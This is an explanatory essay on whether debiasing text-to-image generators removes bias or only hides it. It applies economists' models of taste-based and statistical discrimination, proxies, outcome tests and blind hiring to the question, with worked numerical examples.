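# Does debiasing text-to-image models remove bias or hide its signal? Taste-based and statistical discrimination applied to image generators

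## What does it mean to say that debiasing hides bias instead of removing it?

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, is a well-known example, and OpenAI and Google sell their own generators. Researchers who count the people in these pictures have repeatedly found that some groups appear far too often in some roles. Developers have responded with debiasing, which means changing the prompt, the model or the generating process to bring the counts closer to a chosen target, such as equal numbers of women and men. Critics object that a better count may hide the bias without removing it. To judge that objection, we need to know something about what determines which person a model depicts and what else appears in the picture.

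### From a prompt to a picture

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual model design into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that reflect how people have used those words. A generator uses these numbers to make a compressed picture, and a decoder expands it to full size.

The most familiar kind of generator is a diffusion model. Its training starts from real pictures with captions. The training program blurs each picture with random noise according to a simple recipe:

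noisy picture = *a* × clean picture + *b* × noise

Here *a* shrinks and *b* grows as the noise gets heavier. The generator learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. Flow-matching models are newer and follow a smoother path from noise to picture, but they have the same three parts.

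A six-word prompt specifies very little of the finished image. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to read the internal state of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at three points in a 28-step run and answer questions about the finished picture. Some questions concerned details that the prompt never gave, such as the colour of the letter (dark green) for the prompt "capital letter a". Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while clothing, hair and colours became much more readable later. The details may well be fixed in that order, but the experiment measures when a detail becomes readable, and it could be fixed earlier than that.

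### The person nobody specified

The prompt "a photo of a chief executive" doesn't specify gender, race or age. These are protected attributes, meaning group identities on which people judge fairness. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of social bias in image generators, tests these three. A prompt that names no protected attribute is a neutral prompt, and one that does, such as "a photo of a female chief executive", is an explicit prompt.

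A photograph of a face almost always suggests a gender, even when the sentence describing it doesn't. *A Friendly Face* (2023), a study of vague prompts, had a category for pictures that give no gender information, for instance because the face is out of view. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) proposed that systems could either reproduce the vagueness of the prompt or return a range of pictures that covers its possible meanings. An ordinary portrait of a chief executive instead shows one person who looks like a man or a woman, of some apparent race and age.

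The person in the picture depends partly on the starting noise, so the same prompt gives different people on different runs. A single picture of a male executive is therefore no evidence of bias, but 95 men in 100 pictures of executives would be.

Defaults of that size are common. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 pictures with two commercial generators, using four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable, and labelled the faces with analysis software, which classed about 96% as white. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 gave 70.6% men, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gave 93.7% women. The OpenAI figure also depended heavily on the wording, with 99.2% men for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone". Since those two phrases describe the same population, the results look more like associations with particular words than the model's estimate of who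 exists in the world.

Occupations show a steadier pattern. Luo and colleagues' example of a default is "CEO" drawn exclusively as white men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers 20 occupations and four generations of Stable Diffusion, and 76.4% of its 8,000 pictures show men. Women's share of the pictures was on average 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the American workforce, depending on the model. Models can also exaggerate the skew in their training data. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which women made up about a quarter of the engineers in the training pictures but about a tenth of those the model produced.

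These figures show a skew, but whether it is unfair depends on the standard used to judge it. Smith and colleagues complain that researchers often fail to distinguish a skew from an unfair one. One standard is equal shares, which people assume when they say that half the executives should be women. Another is the make-up of the real workforce, which gives a different answer for chief executives.

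### Cues and proxies

A picture of a chief executive shows the person's clothes, posture and expression as well as their gender, and perhaps a desk with someone on the other side of it. Such a feature is a group-typical cue if it appears more often with one group than with another. Balestri found cues of this kind by systematically inspecting the pictures by eye. The women often wore blush or contouring, and the men more often had flat, cool lighting. The make-up was frequent enough that it may have shifted the skin-tone measurements. *Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) found subtle biases in facial expression across three generators, as well as the usual skews in gender and race.

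Explicit prompts are a good way to find such cues. When a user requests a hundred male chief executives and a hundred female ones, the prompts fix the gender ratio, so any differences in clothing or setting between the two groups come from the model. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a policy brief on Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E, reported that stereotypes appeared whether or not the prompt mentioned a group.

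A cue becomes a proxy when a person or system uses it to infer someone's group, or uses it in place of the group when making a decision. The idea is old in American discrimination law, where a lender who turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods may be discriminating by race without ever recording anyone's race. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, applied this legal idea to pictures. They put surnames, places and occupations into prompts that never mention race, then compared the apparent race of the people in the pictures with census figures. In their study the proxy is in the prompt, but it can also be in the picture, where a viewer or another program picks it up.

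Economists have long been interested in proxies because they study employers, who often know little about the people they turn away. Economists explain unequal treatment in two main ways. Taste-based discrimination is unequal treatment by someone who will give something up to avoid a group. Statistical discrimination is unequal treatment that results from using group membership to estimate something unobserved about an individual.

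### Half the executives are women

Suppose a developer debiases a generator so that "a photo of a chief executive" returns women half the time, but most of the men sit behind the desk in a dark suit, while most of the women stand beside it holding a notepad, posed and dressed as assistants. The developer has balanced the number of men and women, but the images still reflect the stereotype that men lead and women assist.

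A little probability makes the question sharper. For any prompt,

P(gender and pose) = P(gender) × P(pose, given gender)

Balancing changes how often each group appears for a neutral prompt, so it changes P(gender). It can leave the other factor, how each gender is depicted, unchanged. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 executives are men before balancing. 80% of the men and 30% of the women sit behind the desk, and everyone else stands with the notepad. After balancing, half the executives are women, but still 80% of the men and 30% of the women sit behind the desk.

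| Per 100 pictures | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Men behind the desk | 72 | 40 |
| Men with the notepad | 18 | 10 |
| Women behind the desk | 3 | 15 |
| Women with the notepad | 7 | 35 |

The count is now perfect, but someone who saw only the pose, with the head cropped out, could guess the gender correctly 75 times in 100, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. The pose is a proxy for gender, and the link between them is a residual association, meaning one that remains after debiasing. There are also five times as many pictures of a woman with a notepad as before.

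Whether the developer has hidden the bias depends on what the bias was. If it was the shortage of women, balancing has removed it, and a user who wants a woman behind the desk will find one five times as often. That is a real gain, and it is unfair to call it hiding. If the bias was a link between women and junior rank, balancing has left it just as strong and made it harder to notice, because the share of women, which auditors report most often, now looks fine. The notepad matters because it suggests rank as well as gender. Longer hair on the women would be just as useful for guessing gender from the cropped pictures, but far fewer people would object to it.

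The claim that debiasing hides bias is older than image generators. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, made it about word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how much closer it was to "he" or "she", and had debiased the embeddings by setting that difference to zero. This worked perfectly by their own measure, but Gonen and Goldberg found that words kept many of their old neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". They also took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They concluded that the method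 was "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it".

Their result concerns lists of words, so it is not evidence about pictures, but it does provide a usable definition of "hiding". Bias is hidden when the chosen measure reaches its target but the group is still easy to recover from everything else. This happens, whether or not anyone intends it, whenever a method corrects the measured quantity and the association is spread over many others.

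The executive with the notepad is hypothetical, and the one published test of nearly the same prompt came out differently. *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026), a trade article in Mind the Product, reports that when asked for "a photorealistic image of a CEO", ChatGPT drew a white man in his mid-50s in a corner office. With an added instruction to avoid stereotypes, it drew a middle-aged woman with short dark hair, still in the executive office. One picture of each kind is too few to establish a pattern, but the second shows that changing the person's gender doesn't always demote them. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2024) is a closer match to the hypothetical. It found that DALL-E 3, now an old model, could go against stereotype when it drew one person but fall back on a male chief executive and a female assistant when it drew both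 together.

### Two separate literatures

Gary Becker set out the taste-based account of labour-market discrimination in 1957, and Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow set out the statistical one in the early 1970s. Computer scientists developed the research on bias in image generators half a century later and took most of their measures from machine learning. Even Zhou and colleagues, who filed their study under economics, define bias as a departure from statistical parity, the machine-learning term for equal shares.

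The two fields do meet where a program helps to decide about people, such as who gets a job. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (2020), which models employers who adopt fair hiring algorithms, discusses Becker, Arrow and Phelps at some length, and *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (2023) compares its own model with both kinds of discrimination. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests fourteen language models with paired résumés, a method that economists use on real employers.

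Pictures have had much less of this attention. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, come fairly close to explaining stereotyped pictures as statistical discrimination. They asked ChatGPT to predict the incomes of 6,041 Americans, and when it had only age, race and gender to go on, it gave essentially the same answer for people with the same characteristics. They argue that generative AI in general makes individuals seem closer to their group's average than they are, and they mention stereotyped pictures as an example. But they reserve the term "statistical discrimination" for what follows when someone such as an employer acts on the averages. An economist's blog post, Market Monetarist's *An economist, a basketball player, and a Muslim woman* (2024), applies the term to a picture. Asked to draw those three people, ChatGPT produced a man in a suit, a tall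 black man and a woman in a headscarf. The post explains this result as statistical discrimination but offers no model or test.

No published paper appears to apply Becker's or Phelps's model to an image generator, so the comparison is an analogy that still needs testing. In Phelps's model, an employer knows an applicant's group and guesses the applicant's ability. A generator given a neutral prompt works in the opposite direction, inferring the group from the job title, which makes the analogy less exact. The match is closer when the gender is fixed, by an explicit prompt or by balancing, because the generator then starts from the group and fills in details such as a desk or a notepad.

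## How do economists explain discrimination, and how do they tell the two kinds apart?

Economists call it discrimination when otherwise identical people are treated differently because they belong to different groups. An employer who pays a woman less than an equally productive man discriminates in this sense whatever the reason, but the reason affects what could change the employer's behaviour. Someone who dislikes working with women will go on paying them less even after learning exactly how good they are, while someone who underestimates them may stop. A similar question arises about an image generator that keeps drawing women as assistants, but economists developed their answers for employers, and they are easiest to follow in that setting.

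### Dislike as an extra cost

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treats a dislike as if it were a price. An employer who dislikes a group behaves as if its members cost more than they do. If their wage is *w*, the employer acts as if it were

*w* × (1 + *d*)

where *d* is the discrimination coefficient, Becker's measure of how strong the dislike is.

If a worker produces work worth 20 an hour, an employer with no prejudice (*d* = 0) will pay up to 20. An employer with *d* = 0.25 will pay at most 16, because 16 × 1.25 = 20. This employer knows the work is worth 20, but if the worker asks for 17, the employer refuses and gives up a profit of 3 an hour. The discrimination is taste-based because the employer is willing to lose money.

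In Becker's model, the average level of prejudice among employers does not determine the wage gap between two groups, because workers can avoid the most prejudiced employers. Charles and Guryan (2007) explain this reasoning for black and white workers in *Prejudice and the Economics of Discrimination*.

Imagine ten firms of equal size in a place where white workers earn 20 an hour. Two of the firms have no prejudice. The third has a *d* of 0.05, the fourth 0.10, and so on up to 0.40 for the tenth. If 15% of the workers are black, the two unprejudiced firms have room for all of them, and black workers earn 20 like everyone else. If 35% are black, the fourth firm has to hire some of them too, which it will do only if 1.10 times their wage is at most 20. Black wages then fall to about 18.18, even at the unprejudiced firms, because those firms don't need to pay more than the going rate. The average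 *d* is 0.18 in both cases.

The most prejudiced employer who still hires black workers therefore sets their wage. Charles and Guryan call this employer the marginal discriminator. More prejudiced employers don't affect the wage, because black workers don't work for them.

### Competition, co-workers and customers

When black workers earn 18.18, a firm that insists on white workers pays 20 for work its rivals get for less. The rivals make more profit, so they can expand or buy the prejudiced firm. As they grow, they hire more black workers, which raises black wages until they match the white wage of 20. Becker saw this himself, but Kenneth Arrow made it a famous objection. Charles and Guryan quote his 1972 remark that the employer model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain".

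Economists have found several ways for the wage gap to survive competition. If workers can't easily find out which firms are unprejudiced, they may have to accept a low offer from whichever firm they come across. Some employers may also favour white workers rather than dislike black ones, and accept lower profits to employ them. Charles and Guryan add that a prejudiced employer who closes down has to find a job, possibly alongside black colleagues, and so may prefer to stay in business at a lower profit. The standard objection overlooks this because it assumes that people lose their prejudice when they stop being employers.

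Workers can have discriminatory tastes too. White workers who dislike having black colleagues will want extra pay to work in a mixed firm. An employer who cares only about profit can avoid paying it by keeping the workforce all white or all black, so the groups work separately but earn the same wages. Arrow (1971) described such a model in *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* and observed that the predicted segregation fits the facts but the predicted equal wages don't.

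Competition is less able to correct discrimination that comes from customers. Suppose some of a shop's customers avoid black salespeople, so that a black salesperson brings in 18 an hour and an equally skilled white one brings in 20. An unprejudiced employer who cares only about profit will pay the black salesperson no more than 18. An employer who pays both of them 20 loses money and is at a disadvantage against competitors who don't. A rival can't win these customers over by offering them something they don't want. The customers may pay higher prices as a result, as the economist Kevin Murphy points out in Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015), but they get the service they prefer.

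In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) called employees and customers "far more important sources" of market discrimination than employers. He saw no reason to expect competition to remove their discrimination unless there were enough efficient segregated firms and markets for people who discriminate and those they discriminate against to work and trade separately.

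### Whose prejudice affects wages?

Becker's unusual claim about the marginal employer seems to have gone untested for fifty years. *Prejudice and Wages* (Charles and Guryan 2008, the published version of their 2007 paper) tested it by comparing racial prejudice and wages across American states.

Charles and Guryan measured prejudice using white adults' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running opinion survey, from 1972 to 2004. The questions included whether respondents would vote for a black president and whether the law should forbid interracial marriage. They left out the questions on government policy, since people can oppose a programme without disliking those it helps. For wages, they used data on full-time working men from another national survey, covering 1977 to 2002, and adjusted for education and experience.

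The survey doesn't identify the marginal employer, so they approximated. If 10% of a state's workforce was black, they used the white person at the 10th percentile of prejudice in that state. This is the right person if firms are the same size and employers are as prejudiced as white people in general.

In the 2007 version, average prejudice on its own had no statistically significant relationship with the wage gap, but prejudice at the estimated margin had a strong one. Where marginal prejudice was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between states, black wages were about 3% lower relative to white wages, nearly a quarter of the average adjusted gap. Holding constant the black share of the population, black wages were lower where the least prejudiced tenth of white people were more prejudiced, but prejudice at the median and among the most prejudiced tenth made no difference.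 The published article attributes a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice.

A side result on welfare spending supports this explanation. Spending per black resident was lower where the most prejudiced white people held stronger prejudices, but it had no clear relationship with how prejudiced the least prejudiced white people were. Voters decide on welfare spending, and black residents can't avoid hostile voters the way they can avoid hostile employers.

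Still, these are correlations across 45 states, and Charles and Guryan warn against treating them as firm evidence of cause. States with more prejudice may also have given black children worse schools. The main results held up when they adjusted for test scores and, within the South, for class sizes, but those adjustments don't cover every difference in skills.

Adjusting for skills would also not show whether employers disliked black workers or underestimated them. If *d* measured only how far each employer underestimated black workers, they would still end up at the firms that underestimated them least, and the last of those firms to hire them would still set their wage. The survey questions are mostly about feelings, but people who dislike a group often have a low opinion of its abilities too. So the study is good evidence for Becker's account of how a market turns employers' attitudes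 into wages, but weaker evidence that those attitudes are pure dislike.

### Guessing from an imperfect score

In Edmund Phelps's model of 1972, employers have no dislike of anyone. They want the most able worker, but they can't observe ability directly. They see the applicant's group and a test score, which equals the applicant's ability plus some luck, good or bad. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, the best estimate of ability is

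estimate = *γ* × score + (1 − *γ*) × group average

The weight *γ* (gamma) is the share of the variation in scores within a group that comes from real differences in ability. If the test is pure luck, *γ* is 0 and the employer can only go by the group average. If the test is perfect, *γ* is 1 and the employer gives the group average no weight.

Suppose two applicants both score 70 and *γ* is 0.6. One belongs to group A, which averages 60, and the other to group B, which averages 50. The employer's estimates are

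Group A: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66

Group B: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62

The employer marks both applicants down because an unusually high score is partly luck, and marks the second down further because 70 is more unusual in that group. The gap of 4 is 10, the difference between the group averages, multiplied by 1 − *γ*, so it shrinks as the test improves.

| How informative the score is (*γ*) | Estimate, group A | Estimate, group B | Gap |
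|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure luck) | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 66 | 62 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 68 | 1 |
| 1 (fully informative) | 70 | 70 | 0 |

In the economic sense, ignorance means that an employer lacks information about an individual and uses the group average instead. In BiasIG, Luo and colleagues use the word to mean a generator's tendency to over-produce the same group whether the prompt is flattering or not.

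If the group averages are correct, the estimates are also correct on average, so people in group B who score 70 do have an average ability of 62. But some of them have an ability of 70 or more, and the employer underrates them more than equally able people in group A with the same score. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, note that economists sometimes call this "efficient discrimination", meaning only that the employer is making the best use of poor information. Competition might remove discrimination based on dislike, but it won't remove this kind, because an employer who ignored the group would make worse guesses and lose money. An employer who invented a better test would gain, however.

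This can happen even when the groups have the same average. Later versions of the model, beginning with Aigner and Cain in 1977, allow the score to be more informative for one group than for the other, perhaps because the test's designers knew one group better. Suppose both groups average 60, but *γ* is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. If an applicant from each group scores 80, the estimates are 76 for the one from group A and 70 for the one from group B. If both score 40, the estimates are 44 and 50. The less informative score therefore hurts group B when employers hire only the best applicants, and helps it when they reject only the worst.

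### Beliefs that make themselves true

Phelps's formula takes the group averages as given, but Arrow showed in 1973 that employers' beliefs could help produce those averages. If employers expect little of a group, its members gain little from training, so fewer of them train and the employers turn out to be right. Becker gave education, work skills and punctuality as examples of what people may neglect when they expect no reward for it.

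Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury worked this out in detail in 1993, using two groups that start out identical. Training is easy for some people and hard for others, in the same proportions in each group. Employers can't see who has trained, so they rely on an imperfect test.

The numbers in this example are invented. A good job is worth 10,000 to a worker. Training costs 1,000 for a quarter of each group, 4,000 for half of it and 9,000 for the remaining quarter. When trained workers take the test, 20% pass clearly and 80% get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 60% clearly fail and 40% get an unclear result. An employer gains as much by giving the good job to a trained worker as it loses by giving it to an untrained one. It will therefore accept people with unclear results only if more than half of them are trained.

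Suppose employers believe that 75% of group A has trained. Then 86% of the people with unclear results are trained, so employers accept them. Training raises a worker's chance of getting the good job from 40% to 100%, an increase worth 6,000. So everyone whose training costs 1,000 or 4,000 trains, which is 75% of the group.

Now suppose employers believe that only 25% of group B has trained. Just 40% of the people with unclear results are trained, so employers insist on a clear pass. Training raises a worker's chance of a clear pass from zero to 20%, which is worth 2,000. Only the 25% of the group who can train for 1,000 do so.

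The employers' expectations about both groups are correct, although the groups started out identical and differed only in what employers expected of them. A single employer can't end this by being more generous, because people decide whether to train based on how they expect the whole market to treat them.

Coate and Loury studied whether affirmative action could end employers' low opinion of group B. They considered a rule that employers must give good jobs to both groups at the same rate, and found two possible outcomes. More people in group B may train, which improves employers' opinion of them and makes the rule unnecessary. But employers may instead comply by lowering the standard for group B so far that training hardly affects its members' chances. Fewer of them then train, so employers keep their low opinion and the rule stays in place.

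It is hard to say how much of this happens in real labour markets. In a review of research on race in the labour market, Lang and Lehmann judged that models based on "rational stereotypes" had little empirical content so far. That criticism seems fair, since the same starting point in the theory can lead to 75% or 25%. The theory may be most useful as a warning that an accurate belief about a group can still help cause the group's position.

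### Mistakes that look like dislike

Employers can also be wrong about the averages, because of a stereotype or because they have never seen the figures. Bohren and colleagues call the resulting discrimination inaccurate statistical discrimination. They reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tried to distinguish taste-based from statistical discrimination with a formal test, but only seven tested whether people's beliefs were accurate.

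That gap is serious because a mistaken belief and a dislike can lead to the same decisions. Suppose an employer hires people from group A who score at least 70 but requires at least 75 from group B. Again *γ* is 0.6, and the employer correctly believes that group A averages 60, so a score of 70 in group A gives an estimate of 66. At least three kinds of employer would set a bar of 75 for group B.

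| Employer | True average of group B | Average the employer believes | Estimate required from group A | Estimate required from group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes group B | 60 | 60 | 66 | 69 |
| Has an accurate belief | 52.5 | 52.5 | 66 | 66 |
| Has a mistaken belief | 60 | 52.5 | 66 | 66 |

A researcher can't tell from hiring decisions alone which kind of employer this is. Measuring ability helps a little, because if both groups really average 60, the researcher can rule out an accurate belief that the groups differ. Many researchers would then conclude that the employer dislikes group B, since they assume that employers' beliefs about the groups are accurate.

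Bohren and colleagues showed how this goes wrong in an online experiment. They had 589 people answer 50 maths questions and recruited 577 others to act as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles listing a person's gender, age, country (the United States or India) and details such as a favourite film, but no test result. For each profile, employers stated the most they would pay to hire that person. They earned one cent for each question a person they hired had answered correctly, so an offer was roughly a guess at the person's score, though dislike could lower it. Afterwards, the employers estimated how well each group had done.

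| Group | Average offer (cents) | Score employers expected | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 30.71 | 32.08 | 37.01 |
| Indians | 32.85 | 34.80 | 36.36 |
| Men | 31.90 | 34.04 | 38.30 |
| Women | 30.85 | 32.14 | 34.98 |

The employers offered Indians about 2 cents more than Americans, although the Americans had done slightly better. They expected the Indians to answer almost three more questions correctly, which is more than enough to explain the higher offers. If they had known the real scores, the only explanation would have been a dislike of Americans.

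Women got about 1 cent less than men but scored more than 3 points lower, so the usual method would find a prejudice against men. But employers believed the difference in scores was only about 2 points, and accounting for that belief removes most of the apparent prejudice. Bohren and colleagues point out that the rest may not be hostility towards men, because some people may just think it fair to pay everyone similar amounts.

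The experimenters then told the employers the true averages and asked for offers on ten more people. The Indians' advantage fell by half, to about 1 cent. The gap between men and women widened to about 1.7 cents, because the employers had underestimated the difference between their averages. Correcting people's beliefs reduces discrimination only if those beliefs exaggerate the difference between the groups.

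The stakes in this experiment were tiny, the employers knew that researchers were observing them, and the word "India" on a screen may not provoke much dislike in anyone, so the results don't show how common dislike is among real employers. Small gaps also deserve caution, because even tea drinkers got offers about half a cent higher than coffee drinkers. But the experiment does show that researchers using a standard method can attribute a gap to prejudice when it comes mostly from employers' mistaken beliefs.

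### Adding information

Researchers usually detect unequal treatment by sending employers pairs of résumés that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's group. If one group gets more replies, the name must be the reason. But the result doesn't show why the name matters, because employers may still be using it to guess what the résumé leaves out.

One way to tell the two kinds apart is to give employers more information about each applicant. The gap should close as they learn more if they discriminate because of ignorance, but some of it should remain if they dislike the group. The two employers below both start by requiring 5 more points from group B. One dislikes the group, and the other believes its average is 52.5. The table shows how many extra points each requires when applicants take the test several times and the employer sees their average score.

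| Tests per applicant | *γ* | Extra points required because of a belief | Extra points required because of dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

The gap narrows in both columns, so narrowing alone doesn't prove that the employer lacked information. But with enough tests, the gap from a belief goes to zero, while the gap from dislike settles at 3 points, the extra ability this employer demands from group B. Bohren and colleagues prove in a more general model that observing decisions at two different levels of information is enough to work out the dislike.

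This works only if the extra information is of the same kind, such as more customer reviews on the same scale. An employer who has seen an applicant's education and then learns a test score may trust test scores more for one group than for the other, which again makes the two kinds of discrimination hard to tell apart. More information about individuals also can't show whether the employer's original belief was accurate, because the gap closes either way. To check this, researchers have to ask employers what they believe and compare the answers with the facts. They can also tell employers the true group averages, as in the experiment. If the employers ignore credible figures, their stated beliefs may have been an excuse for dislike.

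### Comparing outcomes at the margin

Researchers can use the outcome test when a decision has a result they can look up later, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or whether a driver the police searched was carrying drugs. The test compares these results across groups. If a bank demands more of group B than of group A, the group B borrowers who barely qualified should repay more often than those in group A who barely qualified.

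Comparing the average repayment rates of all the borrowers in each group can be badly misleading, although these averages are much easier to find. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In group A, 20 applicants have exactly an 80% chance and 80 have a 95% chance. In group B, 60 have an 80% chance and 40 have a 90% chance. The last column of the table shows what happens if the bank secretly requires at least an 85% chance of repaying from group B.

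| | Group A, 80% required | Group B, 80% required | Group B, 85% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with an 80% chance | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Borrowers with a higher chance | 80 (at 95%) | 40 (at 90%) | 40 (at 90%) |
| Average repayment | 92% | 84% | 90% |
| Repayment at the margin | 80% | 80% | 90% |

When the bank treats the groups alike, group B's average repayment is 84% and group A's is 92%, so someone who looked only at the averages would think the bank was being lenient with group B. When the bank discriminates against group B, turning away 60 people it would have accepted had they been in group A, group B's average is still lower, and the same person would still see leniency. Only a comparison of borrowers at the margin gives the right answer in both cases.

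Economists call this the inframarginality problem. The averages include many borrowers who were never close to the bank's limit, and the number of such borrowers in each group depends on who is in the group, not on how the bank treats them. Bohren and colleagues cite Ayres (2002) and Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) on this problem.

Finding the people at the margin is hard because records seldom show how close a decision was. Researchers can do it where courts assign cases to judges at random and some judges are stricter than others. Defendants whom a lenient judge would release but a strict one would detain must be close to the margin, and researchers can estimate how those people behave after release.

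Even a perfect comparison at the margin would not prove dislike. A bank that wrongly believes group B is risky will also turn away good borrowers from that group, and those it accepts will repay unusually well. The test can rule out accurate statistical discrimination, in which the bank has its facts right and holds both groups to the same standard, but it cannot distinguish dislike from honest error.

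The recorded outcomes may also reflect discrimination by someone else. Bohren and colleagues mention police officers who are more likely to write down a lower speed for white drivers than for minority drivers, and minority baseball pitchers who change how they play because they expect unfair decisions from umpires. Similarly, the salesperson whose customers stay away has low sales because of the customers' prejudice. The sales figures are still accurate, and an employer who relies on them passes the outcome test.

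The cause of discrimination affects which remedy is likely to work. Better information about applicants helps if employers are guessing, and publishing true group averages helps if employers have exaggerated a difference between groups. Neither does much about dislike, and publishing averages wouldn't help group B in Coate and Loury's model, where employers' low opinion of the group is already correct. Hiding the applicant's group could address all of these causes, because employers can't act on a dislike or belief about a group they can't identify, but it works only if nothing else in the application reveals the group.

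## What happens in hiring when the group label is hidden but proxies remain?

An employer who can't see which group an applicant belongs to can often guess it from a name, a school or a neighbourhood. The effect of hiding the group depends on how accurate these guesses are and on how the employer would have acted if they had known the group.

### How much a proxy gives away

Take the two applicants who both score 70, when *γ* is 0.6 and the group averages are 60 and 50. An employer who knows their groups estimates their ability at 66 and 62. Suppose the application form no longer gives the group but still asks about hobbies, and that an applicant's hobby indicates the right group nine times in ten. If the groups are the same size, people with the hobby typical of group A have an average ability of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59, and people with the other hobby average 51. The employer's estimates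 are now

Hobby typical of group A: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 59 = 65.6

Hobby typical of group B: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 51 = 62.4

The gap fell from 4 points to 3.2, so 80% of it remains. This calculation is slightly simplified because it doesn't treat the score as evidence of group membership. A score of 70 is more common in group A, so an employer who took that into account would raise both estimates and narrow the gap a little.

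One in ten applicants in each group has a hobby more typical of the other group. In group B these applicants get the higher estimate, and in group A they get the lower one, so the average gap between the groups falls further, to about 2.6 points. Within group B, only the applicants with atypical hobbies benefit from hiding the group.

| How often the cue indicates the right group | Gap between applicants with different cues | Average gap between the groups |
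|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

In the invented pictures of chief executives, the pose indicated the right gender 75% of the time. With a single cue that accurate, half the gap would remain between applicants with different cues. But job applications usually contain several cues, which can be more accurate together than any one alone. If three unrelated cues are each right 80% of the time, the majority of them will be right about 90% of the time.

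An employer who dislikes group B can also use the hobby as a proxy. Suppose this employer demands 3 extra points of estimated ability from anyone in group B. If an applicant's hobby makes them 90% likely to belong to the group, the employer might demand 90% of that, or 2.7 points, and only 0.3 points from someone with the other hobby, who is 10% likely to belong. The difference is 2.4 points, which is again 80% of the original 3. A gap that remains after the group label is hidden therefore doesn't show whether the employer is acting on a belief or a dislike.

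### Orchestras and anonymous résumés

Hiding the group should work best when nothing else reveals it. Some orchestras come close to this by putting a screen between the musician and the jury, and a few also lay carpet so the jury can't hear what shoes the musician is wearing. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) studies how such screens affected women's chances, and is probably the most famous evidence that hiding a group can work.

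Goldin and Rouse's records came from eight major orchestras and ran from the late 1950s to 1995, covering 7,065 people and 588 rounds of auditions. Many musicians auditioned more than once, which allowed a comparison of the same person's results with and without a screen. This matters because a screen might also change who applies. If it encouraged less experienced women to audition, a simple comparison of success rates would make the screen look harmful.

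In the working paper, Goldin and Rouse (1997) reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50% and increased her chance of winning the final severalfold. They estimated that the switch to screens could explain between 25% and 46% of the increase in women's share of orchestra places since 1970. People still quote these figures, but the abstract of the published article omits them and instead notes that some estimates are imprecise, with large standard errors, and that one persistent effect goes in the opposite direction.

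Critics have since argued that the results are too noisy to support the famous numbers. Goldin and Rouse concluded that, on balance, the evidence favoured the screen. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but its size is very uncertain.

If the screen did help women, the reason may have been that jurors disliked women, or had a low opinion of them that affected how their playing sounded. Both are more natural explanations than statistical discrimination of Phelps's kind, because a jury hears the musician play and so has much less to guess about than an employer reading an application.

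Anonymous résumés are the nearest equivalent in ordinary hiring. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports the best-known trial, which evaluated a voluntary programme run by the French public employment service. The researchers randomly assigned participating firms to receive résumés with or without names. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that received résumés with names.

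Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. One is that firms chose to take part. If the volunteers were mostly firms that already treated minority candidates well, hiding the names prevented them from doing so. A compulsory rule would also cover hostile firms and might have a better effect.

The other explanation is that employers may be more forgiving of a weak point in a résumé, such as a long period out of work, when they know the candidate belongs to a minority. This fits the earlier example of a test that was less informative for group B, where a score of 40 led to an estimate of 44 for an applicant from group A and 50 for one from group B. If the two groups are equally common and the employer can't tell them apart, both applicants get about 47. The applicant from group B loses 3 points because the employer no longer knows that the test is less informative for them. At a score of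 80, the estimate for an applicant from group B rises instead, from 70 to about 73.

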